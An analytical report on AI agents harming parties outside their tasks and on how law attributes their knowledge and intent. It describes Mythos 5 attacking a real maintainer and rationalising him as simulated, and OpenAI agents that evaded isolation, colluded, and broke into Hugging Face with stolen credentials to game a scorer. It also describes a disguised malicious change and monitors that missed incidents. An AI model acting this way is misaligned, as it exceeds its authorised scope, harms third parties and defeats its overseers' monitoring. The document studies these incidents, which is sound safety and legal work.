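Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for the institute. They produced a compaction summary of Mythos 5's work up to just before it submitted the code. The summary contained the words "persona" and "sim", which falsely described real people. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones and added up to sixteen clarifications, including that the maintainer was not among the exercise's authorised targets and that the consequences would affect real people. They then either let the model continue from that point, with simulated tools and no internet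 connection, or asked it directly about the situation.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the exercise. With all sixteen, it still continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. (The researchers counted preparing for an attack as continuing it.)

They also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 then continued in three runs out of 25. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern in their die-roll experiments, where models usually went on misreporting after a reminder that it was dishonest, but an explicit ban worked. In both cases, describing the harm did much less than forbidding the act. Three runs in 25 is still worrying when the instruction is in capital letters, although models might follow a rule more reliably if it came in the user's own instructions rather than in a summary.

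The summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so it arguably contradicted itself. Part of the explanation may be that Mythos 5 took the plan as settled and the clarifications as background. But Mythos 5 had come up with the plan itself, and nobody at the institute had asked for it.

The records of the models' reasoning suggest two ways in which an agent can have a description of its action as harmful and not act on it. The agent may never consider the description. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The agent may also explain the description away. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often answered that he or she must be simulated, and gave bad reasons. It argued that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions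 for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. It also treated a rule against harm as evidence that no harm was being done, arguing that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer could not be one.

Järviniemi and colleagues found fifteen kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave this answer more often the longer its attack went on. Another model judged that, in 18 of 25 runs, what Mythos 5 had learned along the way counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task, though they admit that their evidence for this cause is indirect.

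Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found a similar bias towards treating real targets as simulated when it analysed the incidents in its own tests. Anthropic also found that its monitoring software would probably have missed one of the incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor that relies on an agent's own account of its actions can therefore also miss the description under which they are harmful.

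Even so, Mythos 5 probably didn't intend the *harm*. By the test of guaranteeing the outcome, it intended to get its code accepted, because that was how it would reach the flag. A simulated maintainer would have served its purpose equally well, so harming a real person wasn't part of its plan. In this respect it resembles Knobe's chairman, who knew about the damage to the environment but didn't need it for his plan. The institute intended neither the code nor the harm.

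### How other models behaved

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but in replays of the incident, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

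The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises in which the agent could attack somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to carry out the attack | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
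| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never went through with an attack, but mostly because it expected the attack to fail, so its 0% is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of its simulated runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

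Anthropic's newer models look much better than Mythos 5, but they also reasoned far more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether a model acts as its developers and users intend). Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of its runs. The institute therefore isn't confident that better training explains the improvement, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the cause. These results all come from hacking exercises with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, and a model that writes to customers might behave quite differently.

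### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Also in July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a flag. Each agent was told that it had to use one particular weakness in the software and would fail if it used any other approach. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

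Some 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible by the permitted method, and many agents set out to get a passing score by cheating. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had got its flag improperly. OpenAI had not implemented that check, but the agents hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and finds that 97 expressed an interest in the scorer. This interest was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. AI agents did this sorting, and METR did not have time to check it in detail.

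If we ask "Why?" in Anscombe's sense, the agents broke into Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, and they wanted to learn about the scorer to pass the task. Neither answer describes anything OpenAI wanted. OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit one weakness in one program, and a score obtained by cheating would not have shown whether they could. The description "doing the task that OpenAI set" was false of the attack, just as "asking for money that the customer owes" is false of a letter to someone who owes nothing.

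The agents knew that the attack was outside the scope of their task. METR searched samples of 10 to 30 records for signs of this and found many. It found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of its task. One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

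A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another refused on ethical grounds to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the other agents if it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be unwanted contact with somebody outside the test. These agents could recognise a harm and hold back because of it, but this rarely limited what they did.

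The agents also divided up the work. One agent, which no human had put in charge, sent hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated with it. Some agents treated the group as an authority that could grant permission. One of them found credentials for another company's service and noted that the others had not prohibited using them. Under Dias Ferreira's rule that authority can't grow as it passes down a chain, the group could not give that permission, because none of the agents had any authority over the service to pass on.

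This division is very different from the one in the overdue accounts, where each subagent lacked facts that another had. These agents shared what they knew in more than 70,000 messages and files, and over 90% of the 533 agents active in the period before the attack soon joined it. Those 533 decisions were far from independent. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a single research model and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so if one copy of a model was willing to join, the rest probably were too.

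None of the agents warned a human either. METR's search found between three and six that even considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. A subagent needs only a suspicion to give a warning, so it seemed likely that some agent in a divided system would speak up. These agents had much more than a suspicion. An obvious way to report problems, and an instruction to use it, might have helped with both excuses.

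One description of harm disappeared again during METR's investigation. The records were too long for people to read in full, so AI agents summarised them. One summary made an agent that had disguised a malicious change as a harmless one seem much less deceptive than it was. Another AI agent, which METR had asked to review the case, suggested that the conduct was less worrying because the other attackers had approved it. METR saw no sign that either summary was deliberately misleading, but the fact that the change was malicious was recorded and still nearly failed to reach the human reader.

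### Recognising a harm and refraining from it

The decomposition argument matters mainly because we expect an agent that recognises a harm to stop, or at least to say something. Mythos 5 was a single agent with all the relevant facts in one summary. When asked, it usually connected them correctly, and then it attacked anyway. The many agents at OpenAI shared their knowledge and still went ahead. Neither case depended on dividing a task so that nobody could see the harm.

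The argument still holds, because descriptions do get lost in the predicted ways. But an AI agent with the whole job might not behave like the careful clerk, who would probably have mentioned the disputes.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose a harm description reaches an agent with probability $r$, and an agent that has it refrains with probability $s$. The description then prevents the harm with probability $rs$. The earlier model of facts that meet by chance was only about $r$. For Mythos 5 with all sixteen clarifications, $s$ was 0 out of 25, so improving its instructions from $r = 0.5$ to $r = 1$ would have achieved nothing. With the explicit ban added, $s$ was 22 out of 25, or 0.88, and the same improvement would have doubled the chance of preventing the attack from 0.44 to 0.88. (Twenty-five runs can't show that $s$ was exactly zero. If the true value were 0.11,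 there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no run in which the model refrained.)

This suggests giving the third subagent a rule as well as a fact. If it knows only that sixty of these customers dispute their debts, it still has to decide what to do about them. A rule such as "do not write to anyone who disputes a debt" removes that decision, but somebody has to foresee the harm to write it.

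It also suggests putting the question to an agent that isn't trying to finish the job, since Mythos 5's answers were much better than its conduct. Its answers were still unreliable: Mythos 5 needed several clarifications before it usually answered correctly, and its answers got worse the longer it had been attacking. When the researchers told it to investigate and report back, it concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models frequently concluded that he or she was real. So the checker should preferably be a different model, and the system should consult it before the work begins. For the overdue accounts, the mail server would send nothing until the checker had compared the list with the firm's promises.

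## When the law holds a principal to what the subagents knew

Suppose the firm made no such check, and one of the sixty customers sues over the letter. If the promise in the charter is part of the contract, the customer only has to show that the firm made the promise and then demanded the money. Breach of contract doesn't usually depend on knowledge, so it is enough that "breaking the firm's promise" is a true description of sending the letter, whatever anyone at the firm knew.

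Other legal rules apply only to someone who acts *knowingly* or *wilfully*. A statute might make it an offence for a firm to knowingly demand a debt in breach of its own published promise. The principal is now the firm, and the manager is one of its agents. Because a firm has no mind to examine, a court could attribute to it what one of its agents knew, add up what several of them knew, ask what the system's programmer had in mind, or apply a standard of conduct that requires no particular state of mind. Does any of these methods identify an intention, or do they all assign responsibility without one?

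### What one agent knows

Treating a principal as knowing what an agent knows is called *imputation*. Under section 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal has notice of any fact that an agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatement, reports a case in which Florida homeowners hired roofers, who bought and unwrapped shingles made by Tamko. Tamko had printed its terms on the wrapping, including a clause that sent disputes to arbitration. A federal appeals court held the homeowners to those terms, partly because the roofers had notice of them.

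The court did not find that the homeowners had read the wrapping. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) describes such a principal as "deemed to know" the facts. *Attribution of knowledge to principal*, a Trans-Lex commentary on international commercial law, explains that principals could otherwise misuse agency by pleading ignorance of what their agents knew.

It is doubtful whether section 5.03 applies to the first subagent, which read the notes about disputes. According to a textbook by Kleinberger (2011), a machine or computer program can't be a legal agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. Even if a human clerk had made the list, the firm could argue that the disputes were not material to the job of copying out names, addresses and amounts. If that argument succeeded, whoever worded the instructions would influence what the firm is treated as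 knowing.

But somebody at the firm presumably wrote those notes. If an employee took the customers' complaints and entered them in the ledger, the disputes were material to that employee's job, and the firm has notice of them whatever the software did later. The firm also has notice of the promise through the manager. The law imputes the employee's knowledge to the firm but not to the manager, who remains ignorant of the disputes. So the firm has notice of both facts, but a court still has to decide whether the firm also knows what they mean together.

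### What many employees know between them

The best-known American case on this question is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and this bank did not report McDonough's. It argued that the rules gave no fair warning that they covered several small cheques cashed together. The court answered that the bank had made a single transfer of cash each time, however many cheques were involved. "Cashing some small cheques" and "paying out more than $10,000" were both true of what the teller did, and the second description created the duty to report.

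The bank was guilty only if it had acted wilfully, which required knowledge of the duty and an intention to disobey it. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the total of what its employees knew in the course of their work. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew them all. In symbols, if $K_i$ is what employee $i$ knows, then

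$$K_{\text{bank}} = K_1 \cup K_2 \cup \dots \cup K_n,$$

and the bank also knows whatever those facts amount to when put together. The bank objected that a jury could now convict it merely for having a poor communications network. The appeals court upheld the instruction, calling it "not only proper but necessary" for a company that divides up its knowledge as large companies do.

If we count only what people knew, this *collective knowledge* rule attributes just two of the three facts about the overdue accounts to the firm. The employee who wrote the notes knew of the disputes, and the manager knew of the promise. No person knew that a demand was going out to those customers, because the manager had asked only for 100 fewer overdue accounts. To attribute that third fact to the firm, a court would have to count what the orchestrator or a subagent knew as the firm's knowledge.

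English law makes that difficult. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales, describes a similar case. A company lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that false statements persuade more of them to sign, and it sends such statements without anyone checking. It is an offence under the Financial Services Act 2012 to make a false statement knowingly or recklessly to induce an investment. The AI system can't commit the offence because it isn't a legal person. A company generally has a guilty state of mind only if a court can attribute one to it from a human, and no human knew of any particular statement. The prosecution could try to show recklessness, but it would have to prove that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. If the prosecution failed, nobody would be criminally liable,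 even though investors had signed because of the false statements.

### Facts add up, but intentions don't

The case for adding up knowledge begins with a sole trader who keeps the ledger, wrote the promise and posts the letters, and so would know about the broken promise. It seems unfair that a larger business should escape the imagined offence because it gave the same facts to different people, particularly when it profits from dividing the work. Ignoring combined knowledge would also reward firms for keeping their departments apart. The argument is stronger for AI systems, because an orchestrator can divide a task among three hundred subagents in seconds, while a firm would have to hire three hundred employees before it could keep them ignorant of each other's work.

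American courts, however, have mostly refused to find a guilty state of mind by combining what innocent employees separately knew. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, give an example based loosely on a real case. One employee certifies to the government that their company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Another knows of a conflict but not of the certificate. The company has made a false statement, but neither employee has lied. In 1988, a federal court in New York held that a company may have its employees' collective knowledge without having a culpable state of mind that none of them has. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected an attempt to prove fraud on the government by piecing together "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from company officials who might never have been in contact.

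Even the Bank of New England case didn't depend on adding together what different employees knew. A teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately filed no report because he was "a good customer". Nyquist and colleagues, who practise at a firm that defends companies, therefore read the decision as an ordinary case of one employee's guilt passing to the employer. But the jury acquitted Murphy of aiding the offence, which complicates that reading. Prosecutors have become less willing to rely on the doctrine. In December 2025 the head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division stressed that it did not want to hold companies liable for knowledge scattered among their staff.

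There is a good reason to treat knowledge and intention differently. The disputes, the promise and the demand together entail that the firm is breaking its promise, so anyone who pooled those facts could work out that the description applies. But one subagent aimed to make a list, one to write a letter and one to send it, while the manager wanted fewer overdue accounts, and no combination of these aims is an aim to break a promise. On the plan view, for an act to be intended under a description, somebody has to give it a place in a plan under that description, and the availability of the facts doesn't create such a plan.

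Adding up what subagents know can attribute too much knowledge to the principal, even if we leave intention aside. A system of subagents may read every file a firm owns in an afternoon. If the firm then counted as knowing everything those files jointly imply, it would knowingly commit every offence that a tireless reader could have discovered in them. The word "knowingly" would no longer distinguish firms that ignored a problem from firms that had not found it.

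A better argument for liability rests on how the firm divided the work. The jury in Boston could also convict the bank for "flagrant organizational indifference", after considering what the bank had done to inform its employees of the law, check that they complied and follow up what it learned. A bank actually does or fails to do these things, so this ground doesn't require an imaginary mind that had read everything. It also answers the complaint about poor communications, because liability requires more than a poor network, though indifference to whether the network works may be enough. Nyquist and colleagues similarly warn companies that prosecutors may see deliberate "siloing" of information as intentional conduct. Courts in civil fraud cases have accepted in principle that a company can be at fault if its own structure kept it from learning the truth.

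The firm in our example chose to use a system that divides tasks as it goes along, which weakens any defense that the orchestrator, not the firm, divided the work. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that a principal's responsibility starts with the decision to act through agents at all, not with the choice of a particular agent. Principals must bear the foreseeable costs of that decision because they keep its benefits. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply American law to a person who picks one AI agent, which then picks others. They treat a careless first choice as negligent selection, but think failures in the later choices fit negligent supervision better.

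On this approach, the first mailing looks like carelessness at most. If the firm hears from sixty angry customers and runs the same request again unchanged, "flagrant indifference" becomes a fair description. The case of the spiteful manager, who separates the list from the notes so that no subagent can object, is simpler because a court can find a real intention in the manager without any special doctrine.

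### The programmer of the trading software

When an automated system acts with nobody watching, a court can look for a state of mind at an earlier time. The Singapore Court of Appeal did so in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it by computer. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's prices, and the list of available orders dwindled. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers might not be able to repay the ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was B2C2's. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written its software to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoins for one ether when it had too few orders to work from. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoins. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for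 309 ether in thirteen trades, which Quoine cancelled the next day.

B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. No one at B2C2 had known the trades were happening, so the majority asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the program, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept such a price, and whether he meant to take advantage of it. It would have been enough for him to have had that type of mistake in mind, even if he had not foreseen this particular breakdown. The court would also have counted anything that he or whoever ran the program learned before the trades. It accepted the trial judge's finding that Boonen had set the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so the contracts stood.

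Under this test, a court looks for what a person actually thought, which is closer to what the principal planned than imputation or collective knowledge is. The test is hard to apply to the overdue accounts, though, because B2C2's program was *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Boonen had chosen the price of 10, but nobody chose the demand letters before the orchestrator did, and the orchestrator's developers had probably never heard of the firm. The trial judge in Singapore limited his test to deterministic programs and expected the law to develop for a computer that might have "a mind of its own".

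We could instead treat the manager as the person running the program and ask what the manager knew. A manager who knew nothing of any disputes would be in Boonen's position, and the court would find no guilty knowledge. A manager who expected the system to need disputed debts, and kept the notes out of its reports, would be like a programmer who designs software to exploit other people's mistakes.

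One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and he proposed asking what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. The answer was easy, because B2C2's own email the next morning had the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance would have reversed the trades. The answer is just as easy for a reasonable credit manager who is shown the ledger, the charter and the letter together. Mance's test combines the facts that the system had kept apart, but it doesn't imply that anyone had actually combined them.

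The majority called this kind of test "wholly artificial", because the traders had agreed to deal through computers and had not reserved a right to review the results. That is a reasonable answer to a professional trader, but it would be a poor one to the firm's customers, who never agreed to let software decide whether the firm would keep its promise.

### Standards that need no intention

Mance was deciding whether to undo a bargain, but Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose similar standards for liability in general. They argue that current AI programs have no intentions of the human kind, so a rule that depends on intention might let people escape liability by using a program. They therefore want courts to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires a person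 to have acted with knowledge or purpose, they say courts should ask instead whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

The Restatement of Torts treats someone who acts knowing that a result is substantially certain "as if" they had wanted it. The phrase "as if" shows that the court isn't making a finding about what the person actually wanted. Negligence law requires reasonable care from everyone, whatever they were thinking. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a list of factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for the purposes of a particular legal rule, without making the system a legal person.

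For the overdue accounts, the result depends on what a careful firm would have done. The firm could easily have foreseen that some customers among the 400 overdue accounts would dispute the debt, and comparing the list with the notes would have taken little effort. Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human. So if the firm would have been careless to let a clerk send the letters without checking, it was careless to let the system do so.

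An objective standard doesn't make every user of AI liable. Ayres and Balkin mention the radio host Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent.

The proposal is less convincing for crimes. Under our imagined statute, a firm whose three human clerks each lacked one of the facts might be acquitted, since nobody acted knowingly, but a firm that used three subagents to send the same letters could be convicted for being careless. Ayres and Balkin reply that rules requiring a guilty mind exist to protect human liberty. The US Supreme Court, for instance, requires prosecutors to show that people who make online threats understood that their words would frighten someone, so that others aren't afraid to speak. Software has no such liberty,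 but it is never the defendant. The defendant's liberty matters little to the case for the proposal when the firm has to pay compensation, but a great deal when the manager might go to prison.

Objective standards also depend on what counts as foreseeable, and AI systems do things that nobody predicted. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that injures an infant after passing an enormous number of tests. Its makers could say they had no reason to expect this. But under English negligence law they can be liable without having foreseen exactly how the injury would happen, and even a very small risk can be foreseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, likewise argues that a developer shouldn't escape liability merely because the harm came about in a new or obscure way. The Law Commission wonders whether the problem is instead that every harm caused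 by such a system is foreseeable, because "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected". Even then, the robot's makers would escape liability if they had taken all reasonable precautions.

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by saying that it caused the harm autonomously. So the firm could not tell a California court that the orchestrator alone was to blame for choosing letters. Defendants may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that they didn't cause it.

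### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Judging by the records of that attack, a court that simply added up what AI agents know would find that OpenAI "knew" of the break-in while it was going on, because hundreds of the agents knew they were breaking into another company's systems, although none had told a human. Agency law avoids a similar result for human agents by making an exception for those who act against their principal for purposes of their own.

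Bonta's allegations are about what OpenAI itself did. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of *knowingly* developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. "Developing models without safeguards" describes the conduct of people at OpenAI, who could know whether it was true. "Breaking into Hugging Face" describes what the agents did, and California doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended anything under that description. California instead says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

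The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to stop the practices, $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, repayment of money wrongly obtained, and any profits that came from the violations. It also reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and disclosed only 27 of them publicly. These incidents bear on foreseeability. Those before July would count most, since a company that has already lost control of its agents several times has reason to expect it to happen again.

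OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were no worse than other companies', but it makes it harder to call the attack unforeseeable.
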